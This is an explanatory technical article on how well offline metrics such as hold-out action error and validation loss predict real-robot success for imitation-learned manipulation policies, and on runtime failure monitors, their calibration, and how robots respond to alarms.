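Cowling's study, published in October 2026, made this comparison on a real robot. Its companion paper, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), describes the task. The robot, an SO-101 arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars, has 30 seconds to pick up a green ball lying with two red ones and drop it in a basket. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations. Cowling held out 25 and trained four kinds of policy (ACT, a diffusion policy, π0.5, and SmolVLA, a compact VLA) on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the others. The analysis covers 82 checkpoints and 930 rollouts from ten fixed arrangements of the balls.

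The table shows rank correlations between hold-out action error and success. A rank correlation is +1 if two orderings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A useful error measure should come close to −1, because lower error should go with higher success. The diffusion policy appears twice because Cowling also trained it on recordings without the idle seconds at the start.

| Policy | Observed | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among networks trained on the same demonstrations |
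|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion policy, idle start removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion policy, original recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The −0.88 for ACT is less impressive when compared with the next column. More demonstrations lower the error and raise the success rate, so the two are correlated even if the error contains no other information. To check this, Cowling simulated results in which a network's chance of success depended only on how many demonstrations it had learned from. The simulated correlations were about as strong as the real ones, and the number of demonstrations alone could have predicted success just as well as the error did.

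Among networks trained on the same demonstrations, the error had no detectable relation to success. However, most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, which leaves each success rate uncertain by about 15 percentage points, so a modest relation could have gone undetected.

Comparing different kinds of policy by their error was misleading. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success on the robot was +0.90 across the five policies in the table, so policies with lower errors generally did worse. Ranking them from lowest to highest error put them in order from worst to best, except for one swapped pair of neighbors. The diffusion policy trained on the original recordings had the lowest error, but it succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts across all amounts of data.

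Part of this reversal comes from the error formula. Cowling scored ACT over 100 future motions and the diffusion policy over 24, which gives ACT a higher error for the same skill. SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because both were scored over 50 motions. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 percent of rollouts and π0.5 in 73 percent.

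Training loss was misleading in another way. The networks with the least data had the lowest training loss, because a network can fit 12 demonstrations almost perfectly, but they also had the lowest success rates.

### The arm that never moved

In the study's most common failure, the arm stayed in its rest pose until time ran out. This happened in 96 percent of rollouts with the diffusion policy trained on the original recordings and in 47 percent of those with SmolVLA. It never happened with ACT or π0.5.

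The recordings suggest why. The operator usually waited before moving, for a median of 2.8 seconds, and these idle frames made up 17.4 percent of all frames. The correct output for most of them is to hold still. On the robot, the arm starts in the same pose, so the policy may also output no motion. The next images then look the same, so the policy can repeat that output until the rollout ends.

Testing a policy on held-out demonstrations can't reveal that it would never start moving. In the idle frames at the start of a demonstration, such a policy gets a perfect score for holding still. A few frames later the demonstrator has moved the arm, and the software scores the policy from that new position, which the policy might never have reached on its own. The average score can therefore be excellent even if the robot would stay still when deployed.

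Cowling tested this explanation by cutting the idle stretch from the start of every demonstration and retraining the diffusion policy. In matched comparisons, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts (5 percent) to 34 of 70 (49 percent). The validation metrics did not predict this tenfold rise. They got slightly worse, although that small change means little by itself because the trimmed hold-out set contains different frames.

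The idle frames probably explain only part of the failure to start. ACT carries out 100 motions at a time, which would last 3.3 seconds at the recording speed, longer than the typical idle stretch. This may have helped it start, but the number of motions doesn't explain why SmolVLA got stuck and π0.5 didn't, since both carry out 50. Lighting also played a part. The room was dimmer during most tests than during the recordings, and in a brighter room the untrimmed diffusion policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light. The hold-out couldn't show this effect either, because the operator had recorded it under the same lighting as the training data.

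Chance differences between training runs mattered too. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations. The networks' action errors differed by about 1 percent, but the networks started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts.

Action error predicted success much better once the arm was moving. Among SmolVLA rollouts that started, its rank correlation with success was −0.81, while its correlation with how often the arm started was only −0.18. The number of demonstrations may explain much of the −0.81 too, since these networks had learned from between 12 and 200. Still, at 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had nearly equal errors and succeeded in 71 and 73 percent of the rollouts that started. Almost all of the difference in their overall success rates came from rollouts in which SmolVLA never moved.

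Cowling recommends reporting trials in which the arm never starts moving separately from other failures, and proposes a test for this problem that needs no robot. Engineers would feed images of the arm at rest to the network and check whether its output would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet shown that this test predicts how often a real arm starts moving.

### Why validation loss can rise while the motions improve

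Engineers often stop training when validation loss begins to rise, since in ordinary supervised learning this suggests that the network is memorizing its data. With diffusion and flow-matching policies, they can end up stopping far too early. In Cowling's study, validation loss rose to between 3.5 and 5.1 times its value at the first saved checkpoint for the untrimmed diffusion policy, and to between 2.0 and 2.9 times for SmolVLA. Over the same period, both policies' action errors stayed level with few demonstrations and fell with many, by up to 29 percent for the diffusion policy and 12 percent for SmolVLA.

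The reason is that the loss tests how the network handles a partly corrupted chunk, while the robot executes the chunk that comes out at the end. An extreme case of flow matching shows the difference. Suppose a network always steers toward a memorized chunk $A'$, while the demonstrator in the hold-out made a slightly different chunk $A$. At the point $x = (1-s)\epsilon + sA$, the correct direction $A - \epsilon$ equals $(A-x)/(1-s)$, but the network outputs $(A'-x)/(1-s)$. Its squared error is

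$$\frac{\lVert A' - A\rVert^2}{(1-s)^2}$$

At $s = 0.9$, where little noise remains, the same difference between the two chunks counts 100 times as much as at $s = 0$. The robot executes $A'$, which may be close enough to complete the task. A less trained network may have a lower loss because it removes noise from whatever chunk it receives, but it may produce worse motions when it starts from pure noise.

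He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that diffusion policies trained on small datasets essentially look up the training image most similar to the current one and reproduce the motions recorded with it. When they showed such a policy pictures of cats and dogs, it still output motions from its training data. So a motion can look normal even when it has nothing to do with the scene in front of the camera.

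Hugging Face's community article *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024) found the same divergence between loss and success in simulation. A diffusion policy's validation loss more than doubled between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps, while its success rate rose from about 40 to 63 percent. By 90,000 steps, both the loss and the success rate had fallen.

### What the metrics are good for

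Cowling recommends using hold-out action error to decide when to stop training. ACT came within 2 percent of its final error after 20,000 to 40,000 of its 100,000 training steps, while the diffusion policy trained on 100 or more demonstrations was still improving at the end. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended every diffusion and SmolVLA run a tenth of the way through, when action error was up to 41 percent higher than at the end.

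This advice needs some caution, because Cowling ran only the final checkpoints on the robot and couldn't check whether success levels off when the error does. In the Hugging Face experiment, ACT's success rate in simulation rose from 53 to 63 percent between 30,000 and 60,000 steps, even though its action error fell by only 0.3 percent. It is reasonable to begin robot trials when the error curve flattens, but further training may still help.

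Training and validation metrics are useful for finding broken training runs. If a robot arm's policy usually has an error of 2 degrees and a new version has an error of 6, its developers should look for a mistake, such as training on the wrong recordings, before they spend a day on trials. They would still need the trials if the error were 2 degrees, because a normal error doesn't show that the policy is reliable.

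### How far the findings carry

Cowling's study covers one task on one arm in one laboratory, with one operator and mostly dim test lighting. The exact reversal of the ranking could easily be specific to that setup, since it depends heavily on a diffusion policy that hardly ever moved. The blind spot seems more general, because any hold-out set made up only of successful demonstrations will lack the situations that a policy's own mistakes create.

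Other studies have found much better agreement. *WorldToken* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.98 between action error on held-out data and success in simulation across 50 policies of one design. But these policies ranged from small networks trained on 50 demonstrations per task to networks over 30 times larger trained on 2,900, and almost any sensible measure would tell the extremes apart. According to the paper, the error does not reliably rank checkpoints of similar quality, though a team usually needs to do this before deployment. *The Great March 100* (2026) compared three policies on real robots and found that those with lower action error succeeded more often. This contradicts a general rule that lower error means worse performance, though three policies would fall in this order by chance one time in six.

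The largest check on a real robot offers little evidence that action error or its alternatives predict success. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 281 policies to grasp a network cable's connector and plug it in with a five-fingered hand, and ran about 1,700 trials. Of the 67 metrics they computed on held-out recordings, only five correlated reliably with successful insertion (−0.70 to −0.80), and only among 21 checkpoints of one kind of policy. All five measured how short, direct and smooth the predicted path was, so they were effectively one metric. No metric predicted how often the hand picked up the connector. Abbas and colleagues suggest that grasps fail at first contact, which replayed recordings don't reproduce.

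### Attempts to build a better metric

One improvement is to measure the error only where it matters. Suppose grasping takes up 5 percent of each recording of the hypothetical arm. Version A is off by 4 millimeters while the arm travels and 1 millimeter at the grasp. Version B is off by 2 millimeters during travel and 5 at the grasp. Version B has the lower average error, 2.15 millimeters compared with 3.85, but it is more likely to miss the bracket.

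*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to find the critical parts of each recording, such as when the robot makes contact or aligns an object with its target, and computes the squared error only in those parts. It also combines overlapping action chunks as the robot would, and tolerates small differences in timing, since closing the gripper a moment early is often harmless.

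Over 27 simulated checkpoints, the new metric had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for the ordinary squared error. The checkpoint with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best checkpoint, while selecting by the new metric gave the best one. The new metric also corrected a reversal like the one Cowling found, in which higher error went with higher success. Among five checkpoints trained on different amounts of data, the ordinary error had a correlation of +0.90 with success, and the new metric had one of −0.70.

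The results on real robots were mixed. Huang and colleagues compared policies trained on four amounts of data on each of four tasks, testing them with new objects and, separately, in new surroundings. The new metric ranked the policies in exactly the right order in four of these eight settings, compared with one for the ordinary error. In one setting, both metrics tended to rate the worse policies higher. The weakest results came mainly from tasks where different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations, so a policy could score poorly just for moving in a different style.

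This metric probably wouldn't have caught Cowling's stuck arms, because it discards most of the recording, including any idle start, and scores the grasp from a position the demonstrator had already reached. Huang and colleagues don't present it as a replacement for robot trials, and they consider it less suitable for long tasks that depend on planning or memory.

An older method uses recordings of failures as well as successes. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, studied grasping policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from the outcomes of attempts. Such a policy contains a function $Q(o,a)$ that estimates how likely action $a$ is to lead to success, given observation $o$. A good $Q$ should give higher values to actions from successful attempts than to actions in general, so one version of the score is

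$$\text{score} = \text{average of } Q \text{ over successful attempts} - \text{average of } Q \text{ over all attempts}$$

Irpan and colleagues computed this score for 15 policies from 4,000 recorded real-world attempts, 40 percent of them successful. The policies' real success rates ranged from 17 to 91 percent, and the score's rank correlation with those rates was 0.94. The usual training error for such policies correlated much more weakly with success, and the sign of that correlation differed between simulated and real grasping.

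This method doesn't work directly on most of today's policies, because behavioral cloning doesn't produce a $Q$ function and demonstration sets contain few failures. It may be easier to apply to policies that also learn from the robot's own attempts, if their training includes a similar estimate of success. Even then, the score would only rank policies and wouldn't give a failure rate.

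## How runtime monitors read a policy's internal signals

A runtime monitor can catch some failures that validation metrics don't predict, because it checks each rollout as it happens. It repeatedly computes a score from the policy's output or from its hidden states, the intermediate numbers the network produces as it turns images into motions. When the score rises above a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The robot can then stop, try again or call someone.

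### From a score to an alarm

The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which it does. Many papers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts that pass without an alarm. A monitor that raises alarms at random has a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

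Unlike these figures, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. If three failed rollouts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two successful ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the failed rollout scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

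Warning lead time is the time between the alarm and the failure. An alarm half a second before the gripper drops a part may give the robot time to react, but an alarm two seconds after the drop only lets the robot end the rollout early. Most papers instead report how much of the rollout had elapsed at the first alarm, because someone has to watch every recording to find the exact moment of failure.

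A test can make a monitor look much better than it is if successful and failed rollouts differ in length. The LIBERO simulator ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds but lets failures run until the time limit, so a monitor that only measured elapsed time would separate successes from failures perfectly. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a monitor of the same name, avoids this by cutting all LIBERO rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one.

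When a policy rarely fails, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is good. Suppose a robot arm makes 1,000 picks in a shift and fails on 10 of them, and its monitor detects 80 percent of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The monitor then raises 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, even though its balanced accuracy is 87.5 percent.

Engineers often set the threshold by conformal calibration. They collect $n$ successful rollouts that played no part in training the monitor, take the highest score in each, and sort these values from lowest to highest. The threshold is the value at rank

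$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the product is 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th smallest value.

If the next successful rollout happens under the same conditions as the 100 earlier ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. It causes an alarm only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5 in 101 chance, or just under 5 percent. This holds for any distribution of scores.

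The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. For any one set of 100 rollouts, the actual false-alarm rate has a 95 percent chance of being between 1.6 and 9.9 percent, or 16 to 98 false alarms a shift for the invented arm. The guarantee also requires new successful rollouts to resemble the calibration rollouts, and in the tests of SAFE, those from new tasks often did not.

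Conformal calibration limits the false-alarm rate but does not guarantee any detection rate. Engineers could use it to hold a monitor that outputs random numbers to a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and that monitor would detect about 5 percent of failures.

A stricter limit on false alarms requires more rollouts. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and fewer than 19 successes, the formula gives a rank above $n$, so no threshold can guarantee the limit. Limiting false alarms to 5 per 1,000 successful picks requires at least 199 successes. The arm can produce those in under two hours, but with the higher threshold the monitor will also miss more failures.

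### Disagreement among samples and between networks

Most recent policies generate motions from random noise, so a monitor can draw several action chunks from the same images and measure how much they differ. In a familiar scene, the chunks should be similar or at least fall into a few clear groups. In an unfamiliar scene, they may scatter because training has not determined which motion is right. A simple way to measure the scatter is to compute the variance of each number across the sampled chunks and add up the variances.

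But chunks can also scatter because a task has several good solutions, such as two ways around an obstacle. *LM-X* (2026), which describes a policy that also estimates its own uncertainty, points out that variety among samples alone does not distinguish valid alternatives from unpredictable control. Sampling also takes time. In *SAFE*'s measurements, generating ten chunks instead of one took 1.52 times as long with π0 and 2.21 times as long with π0-FAST, a variant that produces its output piece by piece.

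Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare two networks instead of several samples from one. They fine-tune the same pretrained policy twice on the same data, shuffled differently each time. Both networks should learn the same behavior where the demonstrations cover a scene well, including both ways around the obstacle, but they can easily learn different motions where demonstrations are missing.

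At each step of flow matching, the monitor compares the directions that the two networks predict from the same point. The score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\frac{s}{1-s}\,\bigl\lVert v_1(x_s,o)-v_2(x_s,o)\bigr\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of steps, $o$ is the observation, $x_s$ is the partly formed chunk on the first network's path, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the predicted directions. The monitor repeats this along the second network's path and averages the results, usually over several noise samples. The weight $s/(1-s)$ comes from a formula that Römer and colleagues derive for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The weight is 0 for pure noise and 9 at $s = 0.9$, so disagreement about a nearly finished motion counts most.

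Over two simulated benchmarks and a real arm, this monitor averaged 72 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 64 percent for the best alternative. Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms about unfamiliar but harmless conditions. On the real arm, the testers had put fruit or a pan in the background, and the policy could sometimes cope with such changes. Two alternatives that look for unusual observations raised false alarms in 42 and 46 percent of successful rollouts, while this monitor, which compares networks, did so in 19 percent. Even at that lower rate, the invented arm would have almost 190 false alarms a shift.

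The method needs memory for a second network and extra computing time for every chunk. The table gives real-arm results for versions that use less or more of these resources.

| What the monitor compares | Balanced accuracy | Added time per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Four networks | 78 percent | 251 milliseconds |
| Two networks | 73 percent | 89 milliseconds |
| Two networks, one noise sample and one step | 70 percent | 32 milliseconds |
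| One network and a copy with slightly altered weights | 68 percent | 29 milliseconds |

The last version is attractive because it doesn't require training a second network. Its balanced accuracy was still at least 14 percentage points higher than that of two methods that rely on samples from a single network.

Engineers can also compute the disagreement from the first images, before the robot moves. For SmolVLA on ten long simulated tasks, this initial disagreement had an average rank correlation of −0.71 with success, so the policy tended to do worse on tasks where the networks disagreed more. Römer and colleagues used the disagreement to decide which scenes needed more demonstrations. With a budget of 150 demonstrations on the real arm, average success over three tasks was 47 percent, compared with 39 percent for the next best way of choosing them.

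### Conflicting chunks and unfamiliar features

A monitor can also look for sudden changes of plan without drawing extra samples. If the policy outputs a chunk of $H$ motions and the robot executes only the first $R$ before the next images come in, the remaining $H - R$ motions cover the same moments as the start of the next chunk. The two sets of motions usually agree when a rollout is going well, but a failing policy often changes its plan with every new chunk.

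Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure this conflict as

$$\frac{1}{D(H-R)}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{v_d}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\bigl|a^{\text{old}}_{R+i,d}-a^{\text{new}}_{i,d}\bigr|$$

where $a$ is the planned position of the gripper, $D$ is its three coordinates, and $v_d$ is how far the new plan moves the gripper along coordinate $d$ during the overlap. Dividing by $v_d$ matters because the same difference is worse in a delicate movement. If two plans for the invented arm differ by 30 millimeters, that is a tenth of a 300-millimeter swing across the bin but three quarters of the last 40 millimeters before a grasp. The monitor also smooths the score over time, with each new value counting for only a tenth, because a single change of plan is often harmless.

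This signal is of no use if the robot executes each chunk to the end, since there is then no overlap. It also misses an arm that moves smoothly toward the wrong place. *VLA-FAIL* therefore adds a second score, which measures how far the network's hidden states are from those it produced on the training data. Before deployment, a computer passes the training data through the network and records the features $f$, the hidden states just before the output. It calculates their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. During a rollout, the monitor computes the squared Mahalanobis distance

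$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

With a single feature, this squared distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, a difference of 1 from the mean adds 0.01 to the squared distance in the first feature but 100 in the second. If two features normally rise together, the distance is also large when one rises and the other falls, even if both values are ordinary by themselves.

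Seligmann and colleagues compute the distance separately for each motion in the chunk and use the largest. They always extract the features with the same noise sample, so that changes in the distance come from the scene and not from chance. The preparation took a little over an hour for one task. During rollouts, the two scores together added 1 millisecond per chunk to π0.5's 77 milliseconds, and 3 milliseconds to the 136 of X-VLA, another VLA.

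The two signals caught different failures in tests on six real tasks. Conflict between chunks worked well when the robot made fast, jerky movements. Feature distance tended to do better when the robot kept repeating the same failed attempt or fell back on a default motion unrelated to the scene. Feature distance also often gave earlier warnings.

The monitor raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues consider only this combination reliable across tasks, but their results are less clear. Their measure combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Over the six tasks, conflict between chunks alone averaged 0.94 with X-VLA, the same as the combination, and 0.83 with π0.5, compared with 0.77 for the combination. Adding feature distance seems to have helped mainly by giving earlier warnings with X-VLA.

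If an alarm fires when either of two scores crosses its threshold, their false alarm rates can add up. If each threshold allows false alarms in 5 percent of successful rollouts, the combined alarm may raise them in up to 10 percent. To keep the total at or below 5 percent, engineers could allow each score 2.5 percent, which takes at least 39 successful rollouts to calibrate.

Seligmann and colleagues had only 20 successes for setting the thresholds at 5 percent. With so few, the rank formula picks the 20th score, which is the highest, so a single unusual success can raise the threshold enough to miss many failures. On a task with blocks, the chunk alarm caught 47 percent of X-VLA's failures and the feature alarm caught 7 percent. Together they caught 52 percent, with no false alarms.

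The monitor can miss failures in which neither the features nor the motions look unusual. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a policy that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction. The monitor would probably also miss the failure in which Cowling's arms never left their rest pose, because the successive plans agree and the scene looks like the idle start of a training recording.

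### Classifiers that learn from past failures

If engineers have recordings of failures, they can train a small network to recognize them. *SAFE* takes the policy's hidden states from its last layer, combines them into one list of numbers $e_t$ for each moment, and feeds this to a network $g$ with two layers. The score is

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau \le t}\sigma\bigl(g(e_\tau)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises this running total for failed rollouts and lowers it for successful ones. A second version uses an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier moments. Either one takes less than a millisecond, because the policy has already computed the hidden states.

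SAFE is based on the idea that failures on different tasks look alike inside the network. In π0-FAST's simulated rollouts, the hidden states moved into the same region when the robot began to fail, regardless of the task. The classifier could therefore be useful on tasks whose failures were not in its training data. On such tasks, SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.78 across four combinations of policy and simulator, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

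On a real arm, however, no method had an AUROC above 0.64 on unfamiliar tasks. The failed and successful rollouts no longer formed clearly separate regions, perhaps because the 13 real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

The method also needs failures to learn from. For the real arm, *SAFE* used 30 failed and 30 successful rollouts per task. The invented arm fails on 1 pick in 100, so collecting 30 failures would take about three full shifts. Engineers may also be reluctant to let an arm fail repeatedly if it can break things.

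Coarse labels are another difficulty. Each rollout usually has only one label, success or failure, and *SAFE* applies it to every timestep. If an arm grasps a bracket correctly but then drops it next to the tray, the classifier learns to associate the correct grasp with failure.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a classifier that finds the moment of failure from the same labels. It learns from pairs of one failed and one successful rollout, and for each pair training tries to reduce the penalty

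$$\max\Bigl(0,\; m-\max_t s_t^{\text{fail}}+\max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\Bigr)$$

The penalty disappears once the highest score in the failed rollout exceeds the highest score in the successful one by the margin $m$. Because the penalty compares only the highest scores, a good grasp before a failure can keep its low score. A second penalty improves the timing of the score's rise. Training treats the steepest rise in a failed rollout's score as the start of the failure, and penalizes the classifier unless the average score after that point is sufficiently higher than the average before it.

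When Park and colleagues instead gave every moment the label of its rollout, balanced accuracy in simulation fell by about 19 percentage points for both OpenVLA and π0. On a real arm running π0.5, the new classifier reached 91 and 97 percent on two groups of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 80 and 88 percent for the two-layer version of SAFE. The new classifier was less accurate on unfamiliar tasks in one of the simulators, at 71 percent.

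These figures are averages over thresholds that allow false-alarm rates of 15, 20 and 25 percent. These rates are reasonable for comparing methods on policies that fail more than a third of the time, as π0.5 did in these tests. At these rates, the hypothetical arm would have roughly 150 to 250 false alarms a shift.

Park and colleagues also compared their classifier with a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, that judged at each step from the camera images so far whether the robot was failing. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 84.3 percent and took about 0.001 seconds per step. The vision-language model had a balanced accuracy of 71.2 percent and took 2.343 seconds per step, long enough for the arm in the invented example to close its gripper on nothing and swing toward the tray.

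The difference in speed is more convincing than the difference in accuracy. The classifier was trained on labeled rollouts of the same policy, while the vision-language model had only a prompt. The test also counted a rollout as a failure if the vision-language model flagged even one frame as a failure. If a model wrongly flags 1 percent of frames, and its errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm in 39 percent of successful 50-frame rollouts. Requiring several flagged frames in a row might have narrowed the accuracy gap.

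### Reading progress from hidden states

An arm that has stopped moving may look normal at every single moment, but it makes no progress. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate progress from π0.5's hidden states, using only successful rollouts. They label each moment $t$ of a successful rollout of length $T$ with the share of time remaining, $1 - t/T$, which needs no human judgment. They then fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the hidden-state numbers plus a constant, to predict that label. During a new rollout, the monitor compares the probe's estimate $\hat{\zeta}_t$ with the remaining share expected at that time:

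$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t-\Bigl(1-\frac{t}{\bar{T}}\Bigr)$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the average length of a successful rollout. If the invented arm normally takes 20 seconds, half of the task should remain after 10. If the probe estimates that 90 percent remains, the score is 0.4. For an arm stuck in its rest pose, the estimate hardly changes while the clock runs, so the score keeps rising.

The probe has about 2,000 trainable parameters and takes 0.026 milliseconds to run. In 600 simulated rollouts, half of them failures, it distinguished failed rollouts from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.91. The better version of SAFE, which was also trained on 300 failures, had a similar AUROC of 0.93. Because the probe's score includes elapsed time, the monitor works partly like a timeout and may also raise an alarm when a robot is merely slow or recovers from a missed grasp.

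The next table shows how many of the simulated failures each monitor had detected as the rollout went on. The threshold was set to give false alarms in 5 percent of successful rollouts.

| Monitor | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0 percent | 19 percent | 54 percent | 64 percent |
| SAFE, two layers | 0 percent | 8 percent | 41 percent | 77 percent |
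| SAFE with memory | 11 percent | 37 percent | 59 percent | 72 percent |

All three missed at least a fifth of the failures, and halfway through a run they had not yet flagged most of them. Some late alarms may be unavoidable, since a robot that drops a part near the end may have done everything right until then.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how well the monitor separates moments after a failure from normal moments on a real arm. They report an average AUROC of 0.78 over six tasks, although the six results they list average 0.72. The monitor did well on stacking a block (0.87) and moving an open bag of candy (0.92). On pouring coffee beans, its AUROC was 0.26, which is worse than guessing. Spilled beans take up very little of the image, and the robot can spill some even when its motions are normal, so the hidden states may barely change. Surprisingly, a probe trained only on other tasks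 reached 0.84 on pouring. With 20 rollouts per task, the results for individual tasks are probably not very stable.

### What the robot can do with a warning

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the arm. Stopping can prevent damage if the arm is about to force a bracket into an occupied slot, but the arm does no work until someone restarts it. Stopping helps only when the monitor detects the problem, so it can't replace a protective stop that works without the policy or its monitor.

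The robot can also back away, return to its starting pose and try again. A retry makes sense if the failure was partly due to chance, such as a grasp that slipped. It is less likely to help if the bracket is stuck under another one, because the policy will probably make the same mistake.

Calling a person for every alarm can take more time than the failures do. At two minutes per call, the invented arm's 10 failures take 20 minutes a shift without a monitor. With the monitor that raises 8 correct alarms and 50 false ones, the worker spends almost two hours answering alarms and still has to deal with the two failures the monitor missed. It would be better to let the arm retry first and call someone only if the alarm returns.

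A robot can sometimes choose the right kind of help before it moves. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system called uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS). The policy generates ten candidate motions, and a network called a world model predicts the camera images that would follow from each. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence. It then treats the choice as a multiple-choice question, assigning a probability to each distinct outcome and to "none of the above".

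UPS keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If a single motion remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, the instruction was probably ambiguous, so the robot asks a question, such as which of two bins the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the policy probably can't do the task, so the robot asks a person to take over. Engineers later use the recorded corrections to train a small additional network that adjusts the policy's motions.

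The threshold for keeping an option comes from conformal calibration. Yuan and colleagues labeled the correct options for 80 pairs of scene and instruction. For each pair, they took the lowest probability the model gave any correct option during the task and subtracted it from 1. With a permitted error rate of 15 percent, the rank formula gives the 69th smallest of the 80 values. If that value were 0.8, UPS would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If new tasks resemble the 80 old ones, the remaining options are guaranteed to include all the correct ones at least 85 percent of the time.

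In one test, a real arm had to put a cup into one of two bins. With ambiguous instructions, it succeeded in 50 percent of trials when an uncalibrated model chose the motion, and in 65 percent when UPS could ask questions. The difference is three successes in 20 trials, which could easily be due to chance. After training on the corrections, the arm succeeded in 80 percent of trials.

The more informative result is that UPS required less human effort. In the cup task, people intervened in 6 percent of the time steps with UPS, compared with 16 percent under an older method that requests help when the networks in an ensemble disagree. When the arm had to insert a block into a hole, the figures were 5 and 26 percent. Yuan and colleagues count a question as a single time step, which favors UPS, but a difference is also to be expected because networks can disagree strongly even when every proposed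 motion would work, while UPS requests a correction only if it predicts that none of them will.

Yuan and colleagues assume that the world model's predictions match what happens and that the written descriptions are accurate. If the world model predicts that a block will slide into its hole when it would jam, the robot may go ahead without asking anyone.

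## Where internal monitors fail

The share of a monitor's warnings that are correct depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose the invented arm fails on 40 of the 1,000 picks in a shift, and its monitor detects 80 percent of failures but raises false alarms on 10 percent of successful picks. The monitor catches 32 failures, misses 8 and raises 96 false alarms, so only one in four of its 128 warnings is correct.

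This share shrinks as the policy improves, because there are fewer failures to catch while the number of false alarms hardly changes. The table assumes that the monitor's two rates stay the same.

| Failures per shift | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80 | 67 percent |
| 40 | 32 | 8 | 96 | 25 percent |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7 percent |
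| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.8 percent |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, which Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, recommend for interpreting alarms. With failure rate $p$, detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of correct warnings is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

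For half of the warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate $f$ has to equal $pd/(1-p)$. This is 3.3 percent for an arm that fails 40 times a shift, but only 0.08 percent for one that fails once a shift. Conformal calibration would need about 1,250 successful rollouts to guarantee a rate that low.

### Recognizing failures afterwards

Many studies report how well a score separates failures from successes in recorded rollouts. A high AUROC on such a test doesn't mean the warnings would be usable. Mahato and Ren (2026) give an example in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks and covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the policy's success rate from 57 to 17 percent. They then fitted a linear probe to the network's hidden states to recognize the last moments before a failure.

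Within failed rollouts, the probe ranked these moments above others with an AUROC of 0.972. However, the rollouts used to fit the probe and those used to test it began from the same states. A score that only tracked task progress might also have done well, since failures tend to come late. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, and didn't refit the probe, its AUROC on failed rollouts fell to 0.689.

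The same probe produced an average of 3.32 separate warnings per rollout when the images were unaltered. Some of these may have been correct, because the policy often failed even with unaltered images. But Mahato and Ren set the threshold using these same rollouts, so new rollouts could easily produce more warnings.

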